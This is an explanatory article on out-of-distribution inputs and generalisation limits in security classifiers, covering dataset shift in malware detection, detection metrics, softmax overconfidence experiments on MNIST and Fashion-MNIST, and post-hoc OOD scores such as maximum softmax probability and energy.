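# Out-of-distribution inputs and the limits of generalisation in security classifiers

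## What a classifier assumes about its inputs

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, called labels. Spam filters sort email into spam and legitimate mail, and malware detectors sort files into malicious and harmless ones. Some newer classifiers sort the messages people send to a chatbot into attacks and ordinary requests. Engineers usually build a classifier by collecting examples that already have labels and running an algorithm that adjusts the classifier until its answers match the labels, rather than by writing rules by hand. The finished classifier gives an answer for every input of the right format, including inputs unlike any of the examples.

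The *training distribution* is the statistical source of a classifier's training examples, for instance the Windows files that one antivirus company received during one year. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input has the correct format but comes from a different source. Security classifiers receive many such inputs because software changes and attackers have reasons to change their own.

### Fitting and testing

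A classifier receives each input as a list of numbers, its *features*. For an image these may be the brightness of each pixel, and for a program they may include its size and the system functions it uses. The classifier f has adjustable parameters θ, and a loss function L sets a penalty for each wrong answer. Training is a search for the parameters with the smallest total penalty over the labelled examples, which Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, write as:

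θ* = argmin over θ of Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Every term in that sum belongs to a training example, so the sum does not directly constrain the classifier's answer on any other input. Minimising the sum also favours any feature that separates the labels, whatever the reason. If all the malicious files in a collection happen to come from one compiler, traces of that compiler lower the loss just as effectively as real signs of malice would. A feature that predicts the label in the collected data but has no lasting link to what the label means is called a *shortcut*.

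Training also gives a classifier little reward for learning features that would reveal an input from outside its classes. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes most predictive models as "discriminative", meaning that they learn only a boundary between classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to tell trucks from cars. The model doesn't need to learn what separates either from a dog, and if a dog shares some of the features that distinguish trucks, the model may confidently classify it as a truck.

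Neural classifiers usually end with a step called softmax, which turns raw scores into class probabilities that add up to one. The largest of these probabilities is the *softmax confidence*. Because the known classes share the whole sum, no probability is left for "none of these". Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, explain why adding a "none" class works poorly as a fix. Someone has to define the class, represent everything in it with a finite sample, and enlarge the model enough to handle the variety. They concede that this might work tolerably for small problems such as reading printed characters.

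To estimate how well the classifier will do, engineers hold back some labelled examples and test on those. *Generalisation* means giving the right label to inputs that were not in training, and the average loss on m held-back examples estimates the expected loss on new draws from the distribution D:

E over (x, y) from D of L(f(x), y) ≈ (1/m) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The approximation depends on the examples being independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same fixed source. A test accuracy of 99% therefore indicates how often the classifier will be right, on average, on new draws from that source. It gives no guarantee for inputs from another source. Shafaei and colleagues write that, without further assumptions, the outputs for such inputs can be "arbitrarily bad".

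### Valid format and familiar contents

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, each from 0 to 255. The number of possible images has nearly 1,900 digits, and almost none of them look like handwriting. A shrunken photograph of a shoe is still a valid input, and a network trained on handwritten digits will classify it as a digit. Shafaei and colleagues gave random noise to five well-known networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The predictions included chain-link fence, poncho and chain mail, at confidences of around 30%.

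The same problem is harder to see with programs. Windows checks whether the computer can execute a file, and it will load any file with a well-formed header and sections. A program from a new compiler passes these checks. The feature extraction software then turns the program into a list of the usual length, so you can't tell from the length that the values lie far from every training example.

### The vocabulary of malware

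*Malware* is software written to do harm, and researchers often call everything else goodware. In practice the labels come from existing antivirus products. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) labelled its Android dataset using reports from VirusTotal, a public service that runs a file through many antivirus engines. It counted an app as goodware if no engine flagged it and as malware if at least four did. It left out the apps in between, about 9% of the collection it drew from. This is a sensible way to get reliable labels, but it removes cases on which the engines disagree, which are probably harder than average to classify.

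A *malware family* is a group of malicious programs that share code or origin, and its members are *variants*. Malware authors keep revising their families by adding functions, adapting the programs to other environments, and obfuscating the code, which disguises it without altering what it does. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) identifies these revisions as the main source of change in malware. Kan and colleagues point out that one variant in the training set may be enough for a classifier to identify many others from the same family in the test set.

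The older way to catch malware is the *signature*, a fixed pattern, such as a string of bytes, that an analyst extracts from a known sample and a scanner looks for in other files. The scanner misses variants that lack the pattern. Learned detectors weigh many features at once, so they have some chance of catching these variants. Their features may come from *static analysis*, which reads the file without running it, or from *behavioural analysis* (also called dynamic analysis), which runs the file in isolation and records what it does. Static features are popular, but *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) reports that detectors built on them often score highly when training and test files follow the same distribution and do worse in real use, where obfuscation and other changes make the distributions differ.

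### Four kinds of change

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) aims to standardise the field's inconsistent terminology. It defines *dataset shift* as any difference between training and deployment in the joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of features x and label y. Since P(x, y) equals both P(x) times P(y | x) and P(y) times P(x | y), one can describe a shift by which factor changed.

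In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relation between inputs and labels, P(y | x), stays the same. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of API calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system, whose frequencies vary over the years. A classifier can still make errors under covariate shift because it learned the relation only where it had examples.

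Class proportions can change too. In *prior probability shift*, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. *Machine Learning Q and AI*, a textbook, gives the example of a spam filter trained on mail that is 50% spam and used on mail that is 10% spam. This kind of shift is the easiest to correct, and *Shift Happens* (2021) explains how to do it with Bayes' theorem. The correction multiplies each class probability by the ratio of that class's new share to its old share, then rescales the results to add up to one. If the filter gave a message an 80% probability of being spam, the new weights are 0.8 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.16 for spam and 0.2 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.36 for legitimate mail, so the corrected probability is 0.16/0.52, or about 31%. The correction requires a good estimate of the new proportions, and it fails if the spam itself has changed.

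*Concept shift* is a change in P(y | x), the probability of a label given the input. Barbero and colleagues give the example of a new malware family whose feature values are indistinguishable from those of harmless apps. They use it to show that a classifier can start making mistakes even though neither the inputs nor the class proportions have changed. A detector's exposure to this problem depends partly on which features its designers chose. A request to read the phone's contacts looks suspicious in a torch app but normal in a messaging app, and a detector whose features omit the app's purpose can't distinguish the two requests.

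The remaining kind of shift, *semantic shift*, occurs when an input belongs to a class that did not exist before. If a classifier sorts malware into ten known families, none of its labels is correct for a file from an eleventh, but a detector that labels files only "malicious" or "harmless" still has a correct label for that file. The new family is a new class for the first system and a change of inputs for the second, so a claim about "new malware" is hard to interpret without the list of labels.

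Real changes seldom occur one at a time. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought that shifts in which both factors change were rarer than the others and, at the time, impossible to solve, but they also observed that adversaries tend to produce this kind, for example in spam filtering. Because it is hard to tell how much error each shift causes, security researchers commonly call all of them *concept drift*, meaning a change over time in the data a deployed classifier receives or in how features relate to labels.

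Alam and colleagues tried to measure covariate shift and concept shift separately in two Android collections, Drebin and APIGraph, using distances between the training data and each later month. Both estimates grew over the first year of testing. The shifts were larger in Drebin, but the loss of accuracy followed the distances more consistently in APIGraph, so a measured distance is only a rough guide to how much accuracy a classifier will lose. They also found that drift was worse for malware than for harmless apps.

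### Labelling correctly and noticing the unfamiliar

*OOD detection* means noticing that an input is unlike the training data, whatever label the classifier gives it. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) distinguishes this from generalisation using the example of a driving system trained in sunny weather. The system should still recognise a car in snow, but if it meets a deer and has no label for deer, it should reject the input. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats changed appearance and new categories as two independent ways an input can differ from the training data.

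A malware detector can label a file correctly but fail to recognise that it is unfamiliar, or the reverse. It may correctly flag a variant from an unfamiliar source while no score shows that the file is unusual. The operator is then relying on luck and will get no warning when the detector mislabels such a file. Or a monitor may report every program from a new compiler as unusual although the detector labels them all correctly, so analysts spend time on harmless files. A wrong label does less harm if the monitor recognises the file as unfamiliar and the system then *abstains*, that is, withholds its verdict and passes the file to a person or another system.

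Research on OOD detection has not always separated the two tasks. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) criticises existing benchmarks because they either left out familiar classes with a changed appearance or counted them as inputs to reject, which penalises a model for generalising. The meaning of "OOD" also varies. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) describe new classes as the main concern of OOD detection. The wider sense, any input from a different source, is more useful for security because a detector with two labels will seldom meet an input that belongs to a third class.

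### Unfamiliar inputs and adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a given model answer wrongly. The usual definition, here from Karunanayake and colleagues, starts with an ordinary input x and adds a small change δ:

x′ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x)

The bound ε keeps the altered input close to the original, often so close that a person sees no difference. Adversarial examples therefore lie nearer to the training data than most other shifted inputs, and Karunanayake and colleagues distinguish them by the malicious intent behind them. Shafaei and colleagues distinguish them by their dependence on the model. An adversarial example exploits the peculiarities of a particular model, whereas an input is OOD because of where it came from, regardless of the model. A photograph of a shoe, for example, is OOD for every digit classifier.

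The distinction is clear enough for photographs, but less so for files. An attacker can often add a great deal of data to a program without affecting what it does, so calling a change "small" means much less. Intent is also hard to establish. Malware authors would write new software even if no detector existed, because they want money, somebody has found a new vulnerability, or phones have changed. Some also study the detectors. *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that developers often check early versions against public detection tools and revise them. Two files may have the same unfamiliar features even though only one was changed to evade detection, and nothing in the files need show which one. A test on naturally occurring new malware therefore includes both kinds of file, while a test on unfamiliar photographs includes none made to fool the classifier. Success on the photographs is weak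 evidence of how a detector will perform against an attacker who can see its verdicts and try again.

### Measuring a detector

Most detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the system raises an alarm. Suppose that a detector scores 1,000 files, of which 100 are malicious:

| Score | Malicious files | Harmless files |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 9 |
| Medium | 30 | 36 |
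| Low | 10 | 855 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

If the operator flags every file with a high or medium score, the detector catches 90 of the 100 malicious files, a *detection rate* (also called recall or true positive rate) of 90%. It also flags 45 of the 900 harmless files, a *false positive rate* of 5%. *Precision* is the share of flagged files that are malicious, here 90 of 135, or 67%. If the operator flags only high scores, the detection rate drops to 60%, the false positive rate drops to 1%, and precision rises to 87%. Accuracy, the share of all files labelled correctly, is a poor guide because a detector that flagged nothing would be 90% accurate.

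Two other measures cover all thresholds at once. *ROC AUC* is the area under the curve of detection rate against false positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half, and 0.5 is chance. In the table, that probability is 99.5% for a malicious file with a high score, 97% for one with a medium score and 47.5% for one with a low score. Weighted by 60, 30 and 10 files, these average about 0.94. *PR AUC* is the area under the curve of precision against detection rate. Summed in steps, it is 0.6 × 0.87 + 0.3 × 0.67 + 0.1 × 0.10, or about 0.73, and its chance level is the share of malicious files, here 0.10. ROC AUC does not depend on how common malware is, but precision and PR AUC fall as malware becomes rarer, even if the detector treats each kind of file as before.

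Studies of OOD detection also use ROC AUC and PR AUC, but the two classes are familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A high ROC AUC therefore means that the system separates these two classes well, and doesn't show whether it can separate malicious inputs from harmless ones. PR AUC needs more care because, as Yang and colleagues note, it has two variants, depending on whether the normal or the abnormal inputs count as positive.

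## A digit classifier shown pictures of clothing

The standard demonstration of how a classifier handles unfamiliar inputs uses two public collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. Researchers train a neural network on the digits, show it the clothing images, and record the digit it assigns to each garment along with its softmax confidence. The labels are useless because no garment is a digit, but researchers disagree about whether the confidence is informative. Some concluded that it means little for such inputs, while others found that it separates the two collections almost perfectly.

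### Two datasets in one format

The digit collection, MNIST, has been a standard benchmark since the 1990s. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) reconstructs how LeCun, Cortes and Burges built it. They started from a NIST collection in which 2,000 US Census Bureau employees had written the training digits and 500 high-school students had written a substantially harder set of test digits. They wanted training and test sets with similar distributions, so they split the students' digits between the two sets and filled up both with the employees' digits. They then shrank each digit to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box and centred it in a 28 by 28 image. The published version has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

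Yadav and Bottou also rebuilt 50,000 test digits that MNIST's makers had prepared but never distributed. A small convolutional network, which scans an image for local patterns, misclassified 0.82% of the official test digits and 1.08% of the rebuilt ones. Test accuracy on MNIST is therefore a fairly good estimate of accuracy on more digits from the same source, so a misleading test score can't explain what happens with clothing. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), people can read essentially all of the digits, and researchers widely consider MNIST too easy for current work.

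Partly for that reason, Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017), in *Fashion-MNIST*, built a harder replacement for the digits from the online retailer Zalando's product photographs. It has 70,000 images in ten categories: T-shirts, trousers, pullovers, dresses, coats, sandals, shirts, sneakers, bags and ankle boots. They trimmed the background of each photograph, shrank the longest edge to 28 pixels, sharpened and centred the result, inverted the brightness and converted it to grey. Of the classifiers they tried, the one that did best on the clothing reached 89.7% accuracy on it and 97.3% on the digits.

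Fashion-MNIST has the same image size, number of classes, file format and division into training and test images as MNIST. According to Xiao and colleagues, a researcher can switch a program from one to the other by changing only the address from which it downloads the data. They intended this for ordinary benchmarking, and people still use the pair that way, as in *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026). The shared format also makes the pair convenient for studying unfamiliar inputs, because any format check that accepts MNIST digits will also accept a picture of a boot.

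### Ten probabilities that add up to one

The layers of a network turn an image into a list of numbers z, the final-layer vector. The network also has a learned weight vector wᵢ for each class i, and the class's score is the product wᵢ · z, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(wᵢ · z) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · z)

With ten digits, the sum in the denominator has ten terms, and each term is also the numerator of one of the ten probabilities. The probabilities therefore add up to 1 for every image, so the largest can't be lower than 0.1. The closest the output can come to "none of these" is 10% for each digit.

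Even a low maximum probability would be ambiguous. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, distinguish *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from overlapping classes, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge about this kind of input. A sloppy digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 should produce aleatoric uncertainty, and a picture of a coat should produce epistemic uncertainty. Softmax can represent either only by lowering the largest probability, so the output doesn't show which kind is present.

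Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores. If every score rises by the same amount, the probabilities don't change, because the numerator and the denominator grow by the same factor. An image that matches no digit can therefore produce the same output as one that matches all ten strongly, if the gaps between the scores are the same. These gaps don't have to be large to produce high confidence. If one score is 2 higher than each of the other nine, the confidence is 45%. A gap of 5 gives 94%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.96%.

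Training tends to widen the top score's lead over the others. The usual loss for such networks is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. This loss approaches zero as p approaches one but never reaches zero, so a network that already labels a training digit correctly can still reduce the loss by increasing the lead. Because the loss covers only training examples, the lead on a picture of a coat is a side effect of what the network learned about digits.

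### Dupont's experiment

At a conference panel in 2017, somebody asked about putting a picture of a chicken through a model trained on MNIST. Emilien Dupont tried this in *Passing a Chicken through an MNIST Model* (2018). He trained a simple convolutional network on the digits, enlarged to 32 by 32 pixels, until it labelled about 98% of the test digits correctly. He then gave it a greyscale picture of a chicken at the same size. The network labelled the chicken a 5 with 99.9% confidence, higher than its confidence for many real fives.

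Since one chicken might be a fluke, Dupont repeated the test with 10,000 images from Fashion-MNIST:

| Softmax confidence | Share of clothing images above it |
|---|---|
| 75% | 88.9% |
| 95% | 74.3% |
| 99% | 63.4% |

The classifier gave almost two thirds of the garments a digit label with over 99% confidence. When he sorted digits and garments together by confidence, the two groups overlapped. He concluded that these probabilities are a poor guide to how far to trust an answer when inputs are so unlike the training data. As a partial remedy, he suggested a second model that estimates how probable an image is under the training distribution.

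The experiment is easy to repeat and the result is striking, but it comes from a blog post about one network. Dupont reported no repeated runs, and he showed the overlap in a picture but did not quantify it. The table gives the share of garments above each confidence level, but you also need the shares for digits to know whether confidence can separate the two. If nearly all digits had confidences above 99.99%, a garment at 99.5% would stand out.

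### Scaling an input without limit

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, gave a mathematical reason to expect high confidence. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a simple function that many networks apply between layers. It replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. A network made of such steps and linear layers is *piecewise affine*: it divides the space of all possible inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant:

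f(x) = Vx + a

Here V is a matrix with one row per class, and both V and a may differ from region to region.

Suppose that you take an image x and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number α. The points αx lie on a straight line that starts at zero. Because the regions are convex, the line can't leave a region and later come back to it, and because there are only finitely many regions, it eventually enters one and stays there. From then on the scores are αVx + a. The constants in a stop mattering as α grows, while the gap between any two scores grows in proportion to α. The class with the largest entry in Vx pulls ahead of all the others, so softmax gives it a probability that approaches 1. Formally, for almost any x and any ε > 0 there are an α > 0 and a class k such that

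p_k(αx) ≥ 1 − ε

The theorem requires that V not contain two identical rows in any region. If two classes had the same row, their scores would rise at the same rate and the gap between them would stay the same. Hein and colleagues call this condition very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it, though they say that nobody knows how to enforce it during training. The "almost" in "almost any x" allows for the remaining exceptions, such as an image for which two classes tie exactly.

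The theorem applies to inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values have a maximum, so a picture of a coat can't lie arbitrarily far from the digits. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images. They still tested the mechanism by scaling up noise images until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. For their ordinary network trained on MNIST, the median scaling factor was 3.58, and in most cases the results were no longer valid images.

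The theorem doesn't give the confidence for any particular garment, and it doesn't by itself explain Dupont's numbers. It does show that nothing built into this design makes confidence fall as inputs get further from the training data. By contrast, Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network, which computes its scores from the distances between the input and stored training examples, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes once the input is far enough from all those examples. Special training can postpone the problem in ReLU networks but doesn't remove it. When they trained a network to give low confidence on deliberately difficult noise, the median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose to about 7,584.

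In the same paper, an ordinary ten-class network got 0.53% of the test digits wrong. Its mean confidence was 0.990 on digits and 0.655 on pictures of clothing at their normal brightness, and the ROC AUC for separating the two by confidence was 0.978.

### Confidence as a ranking

Pearce and colleagues set out to explain results like this one. They collected a dozen statements from papers and talks claiming that softmax confidence can't reveal unfamiliar inputs, and pointed out that published measurements did not fit this claim. Reported ROC AUC values ranged from 75% to 99%, well above chance, and methods designed specifically to capture uncertainty typically added only 1 to 5 percentage points.

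Their main experiment used a small convolutional network of a classic design called LeNet. They trained it on only three of the ten digit classes and used clothing as the unfamiliar input. In one version the network learned its three output weight vectors in the normal way. In the others they forced the vectors into a chosen arrangement and trained the rest of the network around them. The table gives averages over three runs:

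| Output weight vectors | Accuracy on digits | ROC AUC, digits against clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Learned normally | 99.5% | 98.6% |
| Forced, evenly spaced | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| Forced, "lopsided" | 99.2% | 73.6% |
| Forced, "sandwich" | 99.5% | 71.6% |
| Forced, "stack" | 99.3% | 69.5% |

In the "sandwich" arrangement, for example, two of the vectors point in opposite directions and the third lies halfway between them. All five networks read digits about equally well, but the three with badly arranged vectors were much worse at ranking clothing below digits. An engineer who looked only at test accuracy could not tell these networks apart. The lopsided result varied a lot between runs, with a standard error of 6 points, so the order of the bottom three means little.

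Pearce and colleagues propose two causes, and the experiment supports the first, the arrangement of the output weights. They show that, under some simplifying assumptions, the loss is smallest when the weight vectors have equal lengths and are spread as far apart as possible, with the training images of each class in a tight cluster along its own vector. For K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two vectors is then −1/(K − 1), which gives an angle of 120 degrees for three classes. This arrangement leaves a lot of room between the clusters, where confidence is low, so an unfamiliar image that lands there will rank below the digits. Networks that learn their weights freely come close to this arrangement. The researchers found a reasonable fit in five trained networks with between 2 and 1,000 classes, although related classes such as breeds of dog had somewhat similar vectors in the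 larger networks.

Room between the clusters is useful only if unfamiliar images end up there. The second cause is that the later layers of a network respond to the features that distinguish the training classes and discard most other information. Pearce and colleagues describe such a network as a filter. A garment rarely contains the strokes and loops that distinguish digits, so it tends to produce a short final-layer vector. When it does contain some of them, they seldom occur in the usual combinations, so the vector points in an unusual direction. Either effect lowers the confidence when the output weights are well arranged.

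To test the filter idea more broadly, they shrank the digits to 9 by 9 black-and-white pixels, trained a network on them, and gave it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence for each digit were noisy, but all had features that resembled that digit. The filter also worked better in deeper networks. This may be why simple diagrams with two-dimensional data, a common way to illustrate overconfidence, make the problem look worse than it is. With two input numbers there are hardly any features to extract, and the obvious way to make an outlier is to scale up a training example, as in the theorem of Hein and colleagues.

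### A worked example with three classes

The two causes are easiest to follow with numbers. Take three weight vectors of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, and a final-layer vector z of length r that points exactly along the first. The cosine of 120 degrees is −1/2, so the three scores are r, −r/2 and −r/2. The lead is 1.5r, and the confidence is

exp(r) / (exp(r) + 2 exp(−r/2)) = 1 / (1 + 2 exp(−1.5r))

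| Length of z | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9999994 |
| 4 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.33 |

The chosen class is the same at every vector length above zero, and only the confidence changes. Cutting the vector's length from 10 to 4 lowers the confidence by only about half a percentage point, whereas cutting it from 4 to 1 lowers it by 30 points.

Confidence also depends on the vector's direction. If a vector of length 10 points midway between the first and second weight vectors, the scores are 5, 5 and −10, and the confidence is 0.5. Making the vector longer doesn't raise the confidence above 0.5, because the two leading scores stay equal. Real final layers have many more than two dimensions, so a vector can also point at right angles to all three weight vectors. Every score is then zero, and the confidence is 0.33 at any length.

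Pearce and colleagues summarise their account in a formula of the same kind. For K classes, and with c as the largest cosine between z and any weight vector, it makes the confidence approximately

1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−r(1/(K − 1) + c)))

The formula assumes evenly spaced weights and treats all the classes except the leading one as equally distant from z. They offer it as a guide to how images rank rather than as a way to compute exact confidences. They also published the lengths and cosines for four garments given to a network trained on three digit classes, so one can put these numbers into the formula and compare:

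| Garment | Length of z | Largest cosine | Confidence from the formula | Confidence from the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.9 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.994 |
| Second | 2.4 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.681 |
| Third | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.559 |
| Fourth | 1.3 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.611 |

The agreement is rough, and the formula puts the last two garments in the wrong order. The six digits in the same illustration had vector lengths from 8.1 to 10.0, cosines from 0.64 to 0.67, and confidences that all rounded to 1.0. The first garment's cosine was not far below those of the digits, and it differed from them mainly in its vector length, which was less than half of theirs.

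### Clothing first, digits second

The results were worse when Pearce and colleagues reversed the roles, training a network on three clothing classes and giving it digits. The network's confidences on the four digits they show were 0.882, 0.595, 1.0 and 0.998. The third digit had a final-layer vector of length 5.8 and a largest cosine of 0.56. These two measures barely distinguish it from one garment from the training classes, which had values of 5.4 and 0.56. Pearce and colleagues also describe a network trained on certain clothing classes that confused ankle boots with digits.

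Four images are only an illustration, but larger tests gave similar results. The researchers trained a bigger network, ResNet18, on each of five image datasets and tested whether its confidence distinguished images in that dataset from images in the other four. The average ROC AUC was 96.3% for the network trained on digits and 87.4% for the one trained on clothing. One possible reason for the gap is that the clothing classes resemble each other. A small grey shirt may look much like a pullover or a coat, and the networks labelled only 94.5% of garments correctly, against 99.6% of digits. A network should have low confidence on a garment that could be either a shirt or a coat, so low confidence doesn't necessarily mean that an image is unfamiliar.

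Pearce and colleagues tried to split the missing percentage points between two causes. They compared confidence with a score that measures how densely training examples surround an image in the final layer. They attributed the points this second score recovered to the way softmax uses the final layer, since it may assign an unfamiliar image higher confidence than training images, or may fail to separate unfamiliarity from overlap between classes. They attributed the rest to *feature overlap*, where an unfamiliar image and a training image arrive at the same place in the final layer, so that no score computed from that layer can distinguish them.

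Averaged over the five datasets, feature overlap accounted for 7.4 points and the reading of the final layer for 4.2. The paper presents this as a correction to the common intuition that softmax itself is mostly at fault. But the three datasets of colour photographs produced nearly all of the feature overlap. For the network trained on clothing (Fashion-MNIST), feature overlap accounted for only 1.5 points and the reading of the final layer for 9.7. For the one trained on digits (MNIST), the figures were 0.5 and 3.2. The common intuition looks about right for these two datasets.

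### High confidence and good ranking together

Dupont's result and that of Pearce and colleagues can both hold because they measure different things. Dupont counted the garments above fixed confidence levels, while ROC AUC depends only on how the images rank by confidence. Suppose every digit had a confidence above 0.9999 and every garment had one of 0.995. All the garments would count as "over 99% confident", yet the ROC AUC would be 1, and a monitor that flagged everything below 0.9999 would catch every garment. In the worked example, this threshold flags any vector shorter than about 6.6 that points along the first weight vector.

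A threshold so close to 1 is awkward in practice. Engineers can choose it only after seeing the distribution of the network's confidences on held-back digits, and a value that suits one network may be useless for another. Computers also store numbers with limited precision, so very high confidences may all round to exactly 1, which Pearce and colleagues call *saturation*. The affected images can then no longer be ranked by confidence, although dividing all the scores by a constant before the softmax step usually restores the ranking.

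The difference in measures does not explain everything, because the networks differed too. Even if every garment had the lowest confidence compatible with Dupont's table, his network's mean confidence on clothing would be about 0.85. The network of Hein and colleagues averaged 0.655 on the same kind of images with the same number of classes. Their network made fewer errors on digits, and they trained it with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that they describe as well known to reduce overconfidence. Dupont mentions no such penalty. Weight decay may be the main reason for the gap, but the experiments differ in several other ways, including image size, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

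The number of classes probably matters as well. The 98.6% figure comes from a network with three digit classes. Pearce and colleagues report in their appendix that they got a ROC AUC of around 94% when they tested regular MNIST against Fashion-MNIST. Hein and colleagues got 97.8% with ten classes, so the choice of network and training can shift the result by several points. A well-trained digit network will probably score in the nineties.

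A ROC AUC above 90% still leaves a fair number of errors. In Hein and colleagues' experiment, a threshold that accepted 95% of the digits also accepted 11.6% of the garments. With 10,000 images of each kind, the system would reject 500 digits and accept 1,160 garments as digits.

### Inputs closer to digits

Dupont's experiment on a single network is enough to prove that a network with high test accuracy can assign confident labels to thousands of images that fit none of its labels. It doesn't prove that all networks do this equally often, and the other two studies contradict the stronger claim that confidence carries no information about whether an image is unfamiliar.

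But clothing is an easy case. Garments and pen strokes look nothing alike, and few practical systems will receive inputs so different from their training data. Hein and colleagues gave their ordinary digit network several other kinds of image:

| Images | Mean confidence | ROC AUC against digits | Share accepted when 95% of digits are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale photographs | 0.496 | 0.995 | 0.5% |
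| Clothing | 0.655 | 0.978 | 11.6% |
| Random noise | 0.609 | 0.910 | 30.1% |
| Handwritten letters | 0.821 | 0.881 | 36.9% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 0.999 | 0.220 | 100% |

The classifier accepted more than a third of the letters as digits. Some of these errors are excusable, because a handwritten "o" may look exactly like a zero. Even so, among the inputs that nobody had tampered with, confidence worked worst on those that most resembled the training data. For the images in the last row, the researchers started from noise and adjusted the pixels to raise the network's confidence. These images typically ranked above real digits, although they contained nothing that looked like a digit. Pearce and colleagues deliberately left such manipulated inputs out of their study.

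The clothing test also can't measure generalisation. A garment has no correct label among the ten digits, so there is no accuracy to compute, and the test can only show whether the system detects that the image is unfamiliar. The students' digits in the original NIST collection could have tested generalisation, since a classifier trained only on the employees' handwriting could still have labelled them correctly. A new malicious program is more like a student's digit than a coat, because one of the detector's two labels, "malicious" and "harmless", is correct for it.

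Pearce and colleagues caution that confidence may be less effective outside their benchmarks, which pair easily distinguished classes with an arbitrarily chosen, unrelated dataset. In one supporting result they cite, another group trained a network on a mixture of ordinary MNIST digits and artificial ones that were ambiguous between two or more classes. Low confidence was therefore appropriate for much of the training data, and the ROC AUC for separating that data from clothing by confidence was 84%.

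## Scores that flag unfamiliar inputs, and where they fail

A typical OOD detector computes a number s(x) for each input and compares it with a threshold λ:

accept x if s(x) ≥ λ; otherwise flag x as unfamiliar

A high score should mean that the input resembles the training data. Softmax confidence, which Pearce and colleagues measured on digits and clothing, is one such score, and researchers have proposed dozens of others. Many are *post-hoc*, meaning engineers can compute them from a finished classifier without retraining it.

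An operator can set the threshold using familiar inputs alone, for example at the value that accepts 95% of held-back test images. Researchers often report the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts at that threshold, which they call FPR@95. The name can confuse security engineers because a "false positive" here is an unfamiliar input that the detector let through, whereas in malware detection it is a harmless file that set off an alarm.

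### From softmax confidence to energy

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline:

s(x) = maxᵢ pᵢ(x)

This score needs nothing except the classifier. They tried it on a digit network that misread 1.69% of the MNIST test images:

| Unfamiliar images | Mean confidence | ROC AUC against digits |
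|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 83% | 0.99 |
| Handwritten characters (Omniglot) | 86% | 0.96 |
| Greyscale photographs | 87% | 0.95 |
| Gaussian noise | 91% | 0.90 |
| Printed characters (notMNIST) | 92% | 0.85 |

The network usually gave digits higher confidence than unfamiliar inputs, so the ranking was useful even though mean confidence was high in every row. Misread digits had a mean confidence of 86%, the same as the Omniglot characters, so the score is a poor guide to whether a misread digit or an Omniglot character caused an alarm.

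The score was worse at flagging text that resembled the training data. A classifier trained on film reviews separated them from product reviews with a ROC AUC of 0.95. When Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on 15 newsgroup subjects and tested it on five others, the AUC was 0.75. A part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* reached 0.80 against tweets and 0.61 against blogs, which they describe as unusually close to the training distribution.

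The *energy score*, which came into use around 2020, starts from the class scores fᵢ(x) before the softmax step:

s(x) = T log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T)

T is a constant called the temperature, often 1. Unlike softmax, the energy score keeps the overall level of the class scores. The earlier example with three evenly spaced weight vectors shows the effect:

| Final-layer vector | Softmax confidence | Energy score |
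|---|---|---|
| Length 10, along one weight vector | 0.9999994 | 10.0 |
| Length 10, midway between two | 0.50 | 5.7 |
| Length 4, along one weight vector | 0.995 | 4.0 |
| Length 0 | 0.33 | 1.1 |

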